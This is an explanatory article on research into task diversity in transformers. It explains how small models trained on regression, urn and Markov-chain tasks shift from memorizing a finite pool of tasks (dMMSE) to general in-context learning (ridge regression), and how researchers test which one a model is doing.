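# Task diversity and whether transformers memorize tasks or learn in context

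## What is the difference between memorizing tasks and learning in context?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to solve a problem from examples in its input, with no change to the network itself. For example, a language model given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" answers "dog". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model stored French vocabulary during training and used the examples only to identify the task as translation, or whether it has a general method for working out an unfamiliar rule from examples. Researchers study which of these happens, and why, mostly by training small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on artificial problems such as fitting a line or continuing a random sequence. In these experiments, the same kind of network sometimes stores the problems it was trained on and sometimes learns a method that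 also works on new problems.

The question dates from 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) named in-context learning and left open whether OpenAI's GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognized tasks from its training. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained small transformers from scratch on simple classes of functions, drawing a new function for every training sequence. Because the supply of functions was unlimited, memorizing them would have helped little. One model saw 32 million linear functions in training, but predicting with the one closest to a new test function would still have given an error of about 0.2, while the model's own error was below 0.001. Later experiments drew from a finite set of functions, which made memorizing a viable strategy.

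### Weights and context

A transformer turns each item in a sequence into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer usually has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron. Attention compares the vector at one position with the vectors at other positions and brings over information from those that match. The multi-layer perceptron, a small conventional neural network, then transforms the result. After the last layer, the transformer predicts the next item using only the items before it.

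The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what these operations do. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the transformer makes predictions for a batch of sequences, a formula called the loss measures how far off they were, and an optimizer shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. For numerical targets, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For symbols, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct symbol. After N steps, the experimenter freezes the weights.

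A prediction can therefore use information from two sources. One is the weights, which training changes slowly over many examples. The other is the context, meaning the items in the current input, which affects the prediction immediately but is not retained for the next input. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) named the use of associations stored in the weights "in-weights learning" and contrasted it with in-context learning.

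### Tasks, and why there are no examples to memorize

In this literature, a task is a hidden rule that generates a training sequence. Before training, the experimenter draws a fixed set of M tasks, called the task pool, from a wide distribution. For each training sequence, a program picks one task from the pool at random and generates data from it, with no label identifying the task. After training, the experimenter can test the transformer on tasks from the pool or on new tasks from the wider distribution.

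In the linear regression experiments in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), every training sequence is different because the program draws new inputs and new noise for each one. A standard run has 500,000 training steps with 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. With a pool of 1,024 tasks, the model trains on roughly 125,000 different sequences from each task.

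Memorization here therefore means memorizing tasks, not training examples. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word mostly refers to a network that has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones. In this setting, the network never sees the same sequence twice, and only the tasks recur. A model can therefore do very well on new data from every task in the pool, which would usually count as a good test result, and still fail on any task outside it.

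### The regular and the newcomer

An urn holds red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its color, puts it back, and repeats. Two people watch and estimate how likely the next ball is to be red.

One of them is a regular, who knows that the house owns three urns, with 90%, 50% and 10% red balls, and uses each equally often. The other is a newcomer, who knows only that the urns come from a workshop where every mixture of red and blue is equally likely. Their beliefs before the first draw are called priors, and their beliefs after taking the draws into account are called posteriors.

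Suppose that ten draws give seven reds and three blues. The regular calculates how probable that sequence is under each urn. The probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, for the 50% urn and 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, or about 0.00048, for the 90% urn. For the 10% urn it is practically zero. The posterior is about 67% for the 50% urn and 33% for the 90% urn, and the regular's forecast for red is the average of the two urns with those weights, 63%. The newcomer has no list of urns, so the best forecast from the newcomer's prior is the share of red after adding one imaginary ball of each color to the tally, which is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

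The table gives both forecasts for a familiar urn and for a new urn with 70% red balls, assuming the draws match each urn's proportions exactly.

| Urn in use | Draws | Regular's forecast for red | Newcomer's forecast for red | True share of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 89% | 83% | 90% |
| Familiar | 100 | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| New | 10 | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| New | 100 | 50% | 70% | 70% |

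On the familiar urn, the regular is nearly right after ten draws, and the newcomer needs many more to catch up. Averaged over the three house urns, nobody can beat the regular, because the regular's prior exactly matches the probabilities the house uses to pick an urn. On the new urn, the regular's predictions get worse with more draws. After a hundred draws, the regular is 99.9% sure of the 50% urn because it fits the draws best of the three. The regular calculates correctly, but more draws can't correct the mistake because the prior gave the new urn zero probability.

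In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on this game, with 8 to 16 types of ball and pools of 4 to 4,096 urns. They describe the two solutions a trained model can approach as the same calculation with different priors. The memorizing predictor, f_mem, corresponds to the regular and is the best possible predictor for someone who assumes that every sequence comes from a task in the pool. The generalizing predictor, f_gen, corresponds to the newcomer and is the best possible predictor for someone who assumes that the task comes from the wider distribution.

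Training draws only on the pool, so f_mem has the lowest possible training loss, and a transformer that fully minimized that loss would treat every new urn as one from the pool. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call it "rather paradoxical" that models trained on such an objective generalize to new tasks at all. Yet transformers come close to f_gen when the pool is large enough. In some conditions they reach it and later drift back to f_mem.

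### What counts as a task

The experiments use three main settings, and the word "task" covers something different in each.

In linear regression, a task is a vector of D hidden coefficients. Each input is a list of D numbers, and its target is the sum of those numbers weighted by the coefficients, plus noise. Raventós and colleagues mostly used D = 8, up to C = 16 examples in the context, and noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer sees inputs with their targets and predicts the target for the next input. Without noise, eight examples would normally be enough to determine eight coefficients. With noise, even a perfect method keeps some uncertainty, and knowing that the coefficients must be one of M known sets reduces that uncertainty considerably.

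Of the three, Markov chains are the closest to language. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, and a task is the full table of these probabilities. (In the urn game, the next symbol does not depend on the current one either.) Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used chains with 10 symbols, sequences 512 symbols long and pools of 4 to 2,048 chains, again with fresh sequences at every step. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, point out that identifying a known chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one. By a rough count, singling out one of 64 known chains takes as much information as six yes-or-no answers, whereas a new chain with 10 symbols has 90 free probabilities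 to estimate. But to identify known chains, the model has to store every table in the pool in its weights.

Classification fits the pattern less neatly. Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence shows eight labeled images and then a ninth, the query, whose label the transformer must predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) replaced the images with random vectors, each with one of two labels, and put 100 labeled items in the context, one of them always a copy of the query. Because one sequence mixes many items here, M counts item-label pairs, each a separate fact to store. When experimenters reshuffle the labels for every sequence, a task is instead the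 whole set of item-label pairs that holds for that sequence. The earlier point about fresh data also needs qualifying for classification, because individual images or vectors recur during training, though in different combinations.

| Setting | One task | The memorizing solution | The general solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A vector of D coefficients | Store the M vectors and weight them by how well they fit the context | Fit coefficients to the examples in the context |
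| Markov chains | A table of transition probabilities | Store the M tables and weight them by how well they fit the context | Count which symbols followed the current one in the context |
| Classification with fixed labels | An item with its label | Store the label of every item | Find the query's match in the context and copy its label |

The table also shows that a memorizing predictor may still need the context. In regression and with Markov chains, the context is its only source of information about which stored task it faces. Park and colleagues call this use of the context "retrieval" and the general method "inference". Classification is the only setting where a model with the right facts in its weights can answer from the query alone, and the contrast between in-weights and in-context learning applies in full there. Papers that call any use of the context "in-context learning" will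 count both predictors as cases of it. The experiments test the narrower question of whether the model can handle a task that was not in the pool.

### Two senses of "the same loss"

People often say that models trained with the same loss learned different solutions. "The same loss" can mean that the models were trained with the same loss function or that they reached the same loss value.

Most results on task diversity concern the formula. Raventós and colleagues trained all their regression models to minimize the average squared error on the next target, and varied the number of tasks, the amount of training or the network size. (The average runs over the tasks in the pool, so changing the pool changes the quantity that training minimizes, but not the rule for scoring a prediction.) The scores often differed. With large pools, their transformers did well on new tasks but had a higher loss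 on the training tasks than f_mem would have had. Someone who can calculate the loss of f_mem could notice this from the training loss alone, but nobody can do that calculation for ordinary text.

Even language models with equal scores can differ in how well they adapt to other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from sources with known probabilities, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach. Among models close to that minimum, those trained longer did better when adapted to other tasks, although the extra training had barely changed the loss. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and models trained with an added objective designed to make them less useful for other tasks did worse. The study measured adaptation through further training, so it does not bear directly on in-context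 learning.

In the work on memorizing and in-context learning, the closest example of networks scoring equally by different methods comes from classification. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built training sequences in which the query's character always appeared in the context with its usual label. A network could therefore reach perfect training accuracy either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from its weights. The losses of two such networks need not have been exactly equal, since the training loss in these runs kept falling while the networks slowly moved from copying to recall.

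## How can one tell which of the two a trained model is doing?

The urn game suggests a test. Show the transformer some draws and see whether its forecast is closer to the regular's or to the newcomer's. The test works wherever someone can calculate what the two predictors would answer. In linear regression both have exact formulas, which is one reason why Raventós and colleagues chose that setting. (Other researchers look inside the network for the circuits behind the answers. The tests in this section need only its predictions.)

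### The two formulas

A model trained on squared error does best when it predicts the average of the possible targets, weighted by their probability given the context. Any other prediction increases the expected error by the square of its distance from that average. Since the noise in the target averages zero, the best prediction is the new input multiplied by the posterior mean of the coefficients.

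Both predictors start from a prior over coefficient vectors w, weight each w by how probable it makes the targets in the context, and take the average. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², that probability is proportional to exp(−E(w)/2σ²), where E(w) is the sum of w's squared errors on the context examples.

For f_mem, the prior gives each of the M vectors in the pool the same probability. The average is then a sum over the pool:

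ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−E(wᵢ)/2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−E(wₖ)/2σ²)

Raventós and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error". With an empty context all the weights pᵢ are equal, so the estimate is the plain average of the pool. As examples are added, the weight shifts toward the vectors that fit them best.

For f_gen, the prior is a bell curve for each coefficient, with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying it by the probability of the targets gives a posterior proportional to exp(−[E(w) + σ²|w|²]/2σ²), where |w|² is the sum of the squared coefficients. This is again a bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where E(w) + σ²|w|² is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives ridge regression:

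ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs in the context, y is the list of their targets and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, the formula would give an ordinary least-squares fit. The term shrinks the estimate towards zero, but its effect fades as the number of examples grows. Analysts usually have to tune the term's strength, but here the noise and the spread of the tasks determine it.

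Ridge regression uses only the noise variance and the context, not the pool of tasks. A network that computes dMMSE for 1,024 tasks with eight coefficients each must store 8,192 numbers.

### A pool of two tasks

The difference is easiest to see with a single coefficient. Suppose the pool contains only the tasks +1 and −1, and σ² = 0.25. We then give the transformer one example from a new task, w = 0.5, with input x = 1 and target y = 0.5 (the noise happens to be zero).

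The task +1 misses this target by 0.5 and gets a weight proportional to exp(−0.5²/0.5), or 0.607. The task −1 misses it by 1.5 and gets exp(−1.5²/0.5), or 0.011. These are 98.2% and 1.8% of the total, so dMMSE estimates 0.982 − 0.018, or about 0.96. Ridge regression estimates 0.5/(1 + 0.25), or 0.40. The table also shows the results for four identical examples, and for the task +1 from the pool.

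| True task | Examples in the context | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, w = 0.5 | One (x = 1, y = 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| New, w = 0.5 | Four of the same | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| In the pool, w = 1 | One (x = 1, y = 1) | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| In the pool, w = 1 | Four of the same | 1.00 | 0.94 |

On the new task, the memorizing predictor gets worse with more evidence, as the regular did on a new urn. Each example favors +1 over −1 by a factor of about 55, so after four examples the odds favoring +1 are almost nine million to one. Meanwhile, ridge regression's estimate approaches 0.5.

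On the task from the pool, dMMSE is almost exactly right after one example, while ridge regression still shrinks its estimate by a fifth. The gap narrows with more examples, so the two predictors are hard to tell apart when tested only with long contexts from tasks in the pool. Long contexts from new tasks separate them well.

### Loss and distance

The simplest test is to compare losses. Raventós and colleagues measured the trained transformer's squared error on fresh sequences, both from tasks in the pool and from new tasks, and compared it with the errors of dMMSE and ridge regression. No predictor can beat dMMSE on pool tasks or ridge regression on new tasks. A transformer that matches ridge regression on new tasks but has a higher error than dMMSE on pool tasks has learned the general solution.

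Losses between the two floors are harder to interpret. In the example with one observation from the task 0.5, dMMSE's estimate is 0.46 too high. A model that estimated 0.04 would be 0.46 too low and have the same loss, even though it doesn't behave like dMMSE.

Raventós and colleagues therefore also compared the predictions directly. At every position in a sequence, they squared the difference between the transformer's prediction and that of dMMSE or ridge regression. They then averaged over positions and sequences, and divided by D to make problems of different size comparable. With two predictors and two kinds of task, this gives four distances. A distance of zero means the transformer and the predictor make identical predictions.

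Two of the four distances duplicate information already in the loss. On new tasks, the transformer's excess loss over ridge regression is exactly its mean squared distance from ridge regression, before division by D, because ridge regression is the best possible predictor there. The same holds for dMMSE on the pool. The other two distances add information. The distance from dMMSE on new tasks would reveal the model that estimated 0.04. The distance from ridge regression on pool tasks shows whether a transformer that does well on new tasks also makes no use of what it learned about the pool when that would help.

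In a further test, Raventós and colleagues blended two vectors from the pool in varying proportions and measured the loss on each blend. A memorizing predictor does well at both ends, where the tasks are familiar, and badly in the middle, whereas ridge regression should do about equally well throughout. They also rescaled each blend to the average length of the two original vectors. Without this, a halfway blend of two random vectors with eight coefficients would typically be about 30% shorter than either, and the test could not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of length.

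### A score between 0 and 1

To map a transformer's behavior over many pool sizes and training lengths, it helps to have one number per model. Wurgaft and colleagues combined the distances into a relative-distance score:

score = ½ × (1 + [d(h, f_gen) − d(h, f_mem)] / d(f_gen, f_mem))

Here h is the transformer, and d measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. For regression, d is the mean squared difference. For urns and classification, it is a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score is 0 if the transformer's predictions match those of f_gen and 1 if they match those of f_mem.

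In the example, f_gen estimates 0.40 and f_mem 0.96. A transformer that estimated 0.68, halfway between them, would score 0.5. With squared differences, the score is the fraction of the way from f_gen to f_mem, as long as the transformer's predictions lie on the straight line between them. Wurgaft and colleagues state this assumption, and it can fail.

Early in training, a transformer may ignore the context and always predict zero. In the example, such a model is 0.40 away from f_gen and 0.96 away from f_mem, and the formula gives about −0.7. Wurgaft and colleagues clip values to the range from 0 to 1, so this model would score 0, the same as a perfect generalizer, although it has learned nothing from the examples. They mention this case of a constant prediction early in regression training.

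They therefore check the fit before using the score to test their theory. They blend the predictions of f_mem and f_gen in the proportion set by the score and measure how far the transformer is from the blend. This mismatch falls quickly at the start of training. They apply their theory only once the mismatch is above its minimum by no more than 10% of its range for regression, or 20% for urns and classification. They chose these cutoffs by judgment. They also report the absolute distances, which readers need because a model can score 0.5 either by blending the two predictors or by being equally far from both.

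The score has another weakness when the pool is very large. f_mem and f_gen then make nearly the same predictions, so the denominator is small and minor errors by the transformer can change the score a lot.

### Classification tests

In classification, a model can often answer from either the context or its weights. Researchers usually test which it uses by removing one source and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Chan and colleagues designed these tests for the Omniglot characters, and Singh and colleagues adopted them.

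To test in-context learning, the experimenter shows four drawings of one character and four of another. For each sequence, a program assigns the labels 0 and 1 to the two characters at random, so any label the model has stored for them is useless. The query is a drawing of one of the two, and only the context reveals its label. Chan and colleagues mostly used characters that had never appeared in training. They scored only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, which sets chance at 50%. (Had they scored all the labels, a model that merely repeated some label from the context would have looked better than chance.)

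To test in-weights learning, the experimenter keeps the labels from training but leaves the query's character out of the context. The eight labeled images then give no information about the answer, so the model has to recall it from training. Any label from training could be right, so chance accuracy is usually 1 in 1,600.

A model may score low on the second test even if its weights store labels. In the main runs of Singh and colleagues, every training sequence contained a match for the query, so a sequence without one was unlike the training data. Accuracy on this test rose only slowly while accuracy on the training sequences was at 100%.

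They also built two variants. For a stricter test of in-context learning, they swapped the labels of two familiar characters. If one character had label 23 throughout training and the other had 24, the context now labeled the first 24 and the second 23. When tested on the first character, a model that answers 24 is using the context, and one that answers 23 is using the label stored in its weights. The ordinary test can't show this conflict because neither stored label is among the two outputs it scores.

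The other variant changes the in-weights test by adding the query's correct label to the context, attached to the wrong character. The query's own character is still missing. Nothing in the context links the label to the query, yet the networks did better than on the plain test. They apparently used their weights to choose among the labels in the context, which combines the two routes. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) later contrasted in-context learning with a mixed strategy of this kind, abbreviated CIWL. Singh and colleagues had already warned that the two kinds of learning often can't be cleanly separated, since in-context learning may itself draw on information in the weights.

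Trained models can be compared with exact predictors here too, because Wurgaft and colleagues wrote down both predictors for their version of the problem, in which random noise distorts every item. Each predictor compares the query with a list of labeled items and averages their labels, giving more weight to items closer to the query. f_mem uses the whole pool as its list, and f_gen uses the context.

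### Can different beliefs give the same predictions?

Most of these tests infer how a model treats the task from its next prediction. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, object that different posteriors over the task can produce the same prediction. ("Bayes-filtered" is their term for transformers trained on sequences from randomly drawn tasks.)

In the urn game, for example, the regular and the newcomer both forecast red with a probability of 50% before the first draw, so nobody could tell from these forecasts that their priors differ.

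Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression with two coefficients. The context is one example with inputs (1, 1) and target 1, so the coefficients should add up to about 1. They compare a bell-shaped prior with a "spike-and-slab" prior, which favors coefficients close to zero but allows some large ones. Both priors lead to the same posterior mean, (0.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, −1), the target is the difference between the coefficients, so the mean prediction is 0 under either prior. Values near 0 are the most probable under the bell-shaped prior, but under the spike-and-slab prior the probable values form two separate peaks, and 0 is only their average. A network trained on squared error outputs only the average, so comparing outputs can't distinguish the two priors here.

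Comparing full probabilities for the next item is more informative but doesn't remove the problem, because the forecast for the next ball depends only on the average mixture under the posterior, and many posteriors share the same average.

The objection is strongest against comparing predictions at a single point in a sequence. If the first ball is red, the regular's forecast rises to 71% and the newcomer's to 67%, because their priors differ. If two observers of such an urn made the same forecast after every possible run of draws, they would have to hold the same prior. So predictions do contain information about the prior, but extracting it takes many successive predictions.

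### Letting the model continue the sequence

Aswadi and colleagues do this with predictive Monte Carlo, a technique that the statisticians Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced. It needs no access to the weights and works as follows:

1. Give the transformer a context, which may be empty.
2. Draw the next item at random, using the probabilities that the transformer assigns to the possible items. Add it to the sequence and repeat, typically for dozens or hundreds of items. (In regression, a program draws each new input and the transformer supplies only the target.)
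3. Estimate the task from the completed sequence as if it were real data. For urns this means taking the share of each type of ball, for regression a least-squares fit, and for Markov chains a count of which symbol followed which.
4. Return to the original context and repeat the whole procedure, for example 100 times.

The collection of estimates approximates the transformer's implicit posterior over tasks. With an empty context, it approximates the implicit prior.

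The regular and the newcomer show why this works. Suppose the regular has seen seven reds and three blues and now invents further draws. The first invented ball has a 63% chance of being red. The regular updates the forecast as if that ball were real, then invents the next. After a few hundred balls, the regular is almost certain of one urn. About 67% of such runs end near 50% red and about 33% near 90% red, which matches the regular's posterior probabilities for the two urns after the ten real draws. The newcomer's runs end at many different mixtures, scattered around 67% red.

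Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer trained on sequences of zeros and ones, where every share of ones was equally likely. They gave it a context with 5 ones and 27 zeros and generated 1,000 continuations of 450 symbols each. The shares of ones estimated from these continuations closely followed the exact posterior, whose mean is about 18%. With an empty context, the estimates were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as in training.

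For the main experiments, Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers on urns, linear regression and Markov chains, with one model for each pool size. Earlier regression networks output a single number, which gives no distribution to sample from, so they divided the possible targets into 256 intervals and trained the network to give a probability for each. They then measured how far the sampled tasks were from the exact posteriors of f_mem and f_gen. Their main measure, the energy distance, compares the typical distance between points from two different distributions with the typical distances between points within each, and is zero only if the distributions are the same.

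When the pool was small (eight tasks for regression and urns, four for Markov chains), the implicit prior matched the pool. On contexts from pool tasks, the implicit posterior matched f_mem's posterior, though less closely for Markov chains, which have 90 free probabilities per task.

The task-diversity threshold appeared in all three settings. As the pool of tasks grew, the implicit posterior moved away from f_mem's and towards f_gen's. Transience also appeared, with 32 tasks for regression and urns and 8 for Markov chains. During training, the implicit posterior first came close to f_gen's, then moved towards f_mem's. So neither phenomenon is a by-product of comparing single predictions.

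For urns with contexts of 16 balls, the threshold was visible in the sampled tasks but not in the forecasts for the next ball. Aswadi and colleagues attribute this to the short contexts, because the transformer behaves more like f_mem early in a sequence.

When Aswadi and colleagues gave the regression model trained on eight tasks a context from a new task, the samples matched neither posterior, and this remains unexplained. The model may follow some third rule here, or the method may break down. The method assumes that the invented sequence behaves, at least in the long run, like data from one fixed task, so that the order of the items stops mattering and the estimates settle. Sequences invented by f_mem or f_gen have this property exactly, but a trained transformer only approximates f_mem or f_gen, and Aswadi and colleagues know of no practical way to check whether the approximation is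 good enough. A match with a known posterior is still good evidence, since a faulty method would be unlikely to produce one by accident, but a mismatch could come from either the model or the method.

The finite length of the continuations also makes the results harder to interpret. In the regression experiments, the completed sequences had 64 examples, and by a rough calculation, a least-squares fit to that many still misses each coefficient by about 0.07 on average. Even if a transformer computed dMMSE perfectly, the fitted coefficients would therefore scatter slightly around those of the stored tasks instead of matching them exactly.

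It is unknown whether the method would work on large language models. Aswadi and colleagues cite earlier tests in which such models violated a stricter version of the condition the method relies on.

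## What happens as the number of training tasks grows?

Transformers memorize their training tasks when there are few and learn a general method when there are many. Wurgaft and colleagues credit the first demonstration, which used images, to *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). Raventós and colleagues then varied the number of tasks in linear regression.

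### Scrambled digits

Kirsch and colleagues made their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every image with a random matrix and randomly reassigned the ten labels. Both changes stayed the same throughout a task, so the transformer could use the labeled images in a sequence to work out the labels of later ones. Each sequence had 100 images, and the transformer predicted every label from the image itself and the labeled images before it.

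A conventional network that saw only one image at a time served as a comparison. The number of scrambles it could handle grew in proportion to its size, as one would expect from a network that stores every task. Large transformers did not have this limit. Once the pool of training scrambles was big enough, they could also handle new ones.

Before the number of tasks was large enough for general learning, the transformers behaved in two other ways. With few tasks, they labeled even the first image of a sequence correctly and did not improve with further examples, presumably because one scrambled image was enough to recognize the scramble. With more tasks, accuracy rose over the course of a sequence, but only for scrambles from the pool. General learning took at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks. It also carried over to Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. After 99 labeled examples, a transformer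 trained only on digits got the next label right 74% of the time for digits and 62% for clothing, where guessing would give 10%.

Near the number of training tasks where transformers switch from memorizing to generalizing, the outcome depended on the random seed. Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 small transformers with different seeds for each of several task counts. With about 6,000 tasks, some memorized and others generalized, with almost none in between. With more tasks, all of them generalized.

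A larger pool of tasks also made training harder. The loss often barely moved for tens of thousands of steps before it suddenly dropped, and this plateau grew longer as Kirsch and colleagues added tasks. After 50,000 steps, runs with many tasks and small batches were still on the plateau and had learned neither solution. Larger batches shortened the plateau. Using one fixed assignment of labels for part of every batch removed it, perhaps because the model could first memorize something easy.

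In the runs near 6,000 tasks, the generalizing transformers had a lower training loss than the memorizing ones. A small network may be unable to store that many scrambles, in which case a general method would reduce the loss more. So the experiment doesn't show whether a transformer would still generalize when memorizing would give a lower loss. Answering that requires knowing the lowest loss that memorizing could achieve, and nobody has a formula for that with scrambled digits.

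### From dMMSE to ridge regression

In linear regression, dMMSE provides this lower limit. For their standard model, Raventós and colleagues used a much smaller version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Their version had eight layers, with vectors of 128 numbers and two attention operations per layer. For each pool size M, they trained a new transformer on the eight-coefficient tasks described earlier, increasing M in powers of two up to 2²⁰, or about a million tasks.

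Every standard run used 128 million sequences, so a larger pool of tasks meant fewer sequences per task. The number fell from two million per task with 64 tasks to about 3,900 with 32,768 tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error on pool tasks nearly matched dMMSE's, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its error on the pool rose above dMMSE's, while its error on new tasks fell towards ridge regression's. With the largest pools, it matched ridge regression on new tasks.

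This alone would not show that the transformer had stopped memorizing, because dMMSE also improves on new tasks as the pool grows. A billion random vectors approximate the bell curve they came from so closely that a perfect memorizer of them would do well on nearly any task. But the transformer came close to ridge regression with a much smaller pool than dMMSE needed. A pool of 32,768 tasks is still sparse in eight dimensions, where an evenly spaced grid with that many points has fewer than four values for each coefficient. With this pool, the transformer was about as good as ridge regression on new tasks, while dMMSE was still clearly worse.

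The transformer had therefore moved away from the predictor with the lowest training loss and towards one with a higher loss, rather than getting its ability from a pool that happened to resemble the wider task distribution. Raventós and colleagues call this behavior "non-Bayesian", but Wurgaft and colleagues question the label.

### How the threshold was found

In the standard runs the change is gradual, and no pool size stands out as a turning point. Raventós and colleagues located one by raising the batch size at each pool size from 256 to 512 and then 1,024 sequences, while keeping the number of steps fixed. The model therefore trained on two or four times as many sequences from each task, with no new tasks added.

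Extra data favored memorizing when the pool was smaller, but with larger pools it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, on both pool tasks and new tasks. The result for larger pools is unexpected, because extra data gives the network more information about each stored vector, and dMMSE, the memorizing predictor, is the one that minimizes the training loss.

| Tasks in the pool | Sequences per task in a standard run | Model after a standard run | Effect of more data per task |
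|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 | 2 million or more | Matches dMMSE | Closer to dMMSE |
| 1,024 to 16,384 | 125,000 down to 7,800 | Between the two | Further from ridge regression |
| 32,768 or more | 3,900 or fewer | Close to ridge regression | Closer to ridge regression |

When the transformer's distance from ridge regression is plotted against the number of training tasks, with one curve for each batch size, the curves cross between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Raventós and colleagues took this crossing as the task-diversity threshold. Above it, more training data moves the model towards ridge regression instead of away from it. The threshold does not show how close the model is to ridge regression after a given amount of training. A transformer trained on 4,096 tasks, for example, does much better than dMMSE on new tasks after a standard run, but more data moves it back towards dMMSE.

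The crossing also suggests that with far more data, models below the threshold would end up matching dMMSE and models above it would end up matching ridge regression, so the gradual change would become a sudden jump. Physicists reason the same way when they simulate small systems of increasing size to predict a sharp change, such as freezing, in a very large one. The prediction for transformers extrapolates from a fourfold increase in data.

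Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. Raventós and colleagues also trained models with batches of 128, 256 and 512 sequences, adjusting the number of steps so that each model saw the same total number of sequences. These models behaved identically at every pool size, so the number of sequences per task mattered, regardless of how they were divided into batches.

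The threshold does not depend on the coefficients being normally distributed either. When Raventós and colleagues drew them from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values than a normal distribution, the threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. They had no simple formula for f_gen in this case, so they compared their models with a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

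### Are the models above the threshold just undertrained?

Memorizing 32,768 tasks may just take longer than memorizing 1,024, in which case every model would memorize its tasks given enough training. To test this, Raventós and colleagues used a smaller transformer, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, because they could train it for longer. Its threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks (2,048 and 4,096).

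With pools well below the threshold, the small model first approached ridge regression, came closest to it at some step t*, and then turned towards dMMSE. Someone who wanted the general solution would stop training at t*. Up to 1,024 tasks, this moment followed a simple law:

t* ∝ M^0.47

Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the number of steps before the model turned back. If undertraining were the whole explanation, this pattern should continue past the threshold, with the model turning back later and later as the number of tasks grows.

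Above 1,024 tasks, the model's distance from ridge regression kept falling until the end of training, even when Raventós and colleagues extended the runs from 500,000 steps to 2 million, with 512 sequences per step in the longer runs. In those runs, a model with 4,096 training tasks trained on 250,000 sequences from each, twice as many per task as the standard model with 1,024 tasks. The threshold did not move, and the models above it ended about as close to ridge regression as a model trained on unlimited tasks.

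This is good evidence that something changes near the threshold, though it doesn't locate the change exactly. The law fails just above 1,024 tasks, a little before the curves cross. The training schedule also gradually reduced the size of the weight updates to zero, so a model that was about to turn back near the end of a run could hardly have done so. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that models above the threshold move only towards ridge regression. Nobody knows whether these models would eventually memorize with much longer training.

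### Could it be a blurred memory?

The transformer might also get better on new tasks because it stores the training tasks imprecisely. A network that can't store thousands of vectors exactly might keep a rough version of each, and rough versions cover more of the space between the original vectors.

The interpolation test from the previous section measured the transformer's error on blends of two pool tasks. With 32 tasks in the pool, its error followed that of dMMSE over the whole range of blends and was high in the middle. With 1,024 tasks, the transformer beat dMMSE in the middle but did not match ridge regression. With 32,768, it was as good as ridge regression there.

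A blurred memory could produce some of this improvement, so Raventós and colleagues constructed the best one they could. Their "smoothed dMMSE" replaces each stored vector wᵢ with a bell-shaped cloud of variance ε² around it. For each cloud, the best estimate given the context is

ŵᵢ = (XᵀX + (σ²/ε²)I)⁻¹(Xᵀy + (σ²/ε²)wᵢ)

This is ridge regression, except that the estimate shrinks towards the stored task instead of zero. The final estimate is an average over the clouds, weighted by how well each accounts for the context. As ε approaches zero, the formula reduces to dMMSE.

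In the earlier example with the tasks +1 and −1 and a single observation of 0.5, dMMSE estimated 0.96 and ridge regression 0.40. With ε² = 0.25, the cloud around +1 gives an estimate of 0.75 and the cloud around −1 gives −0.25. Their weights are 88% and 12%, so the smoothed estimate is 0.63, which is more than halfway from dMMSE's estimate to ridge regression's.

For each pool size, Raventós and colleagues searched for the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, which gave the smoothed predictor an advantage that a network in training doesn't have. The transformer still did better than the smoothed predictor from 2¹³ tasks on, so blurring every task equally can't explain its performance.

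The test does not rule out that a network stores some tasks well and others hardly at all. Gibson and colleagues found this with Markov chains, where models trained on more than about 256 chains memorized only some of them.

### Larger problems and larger networks

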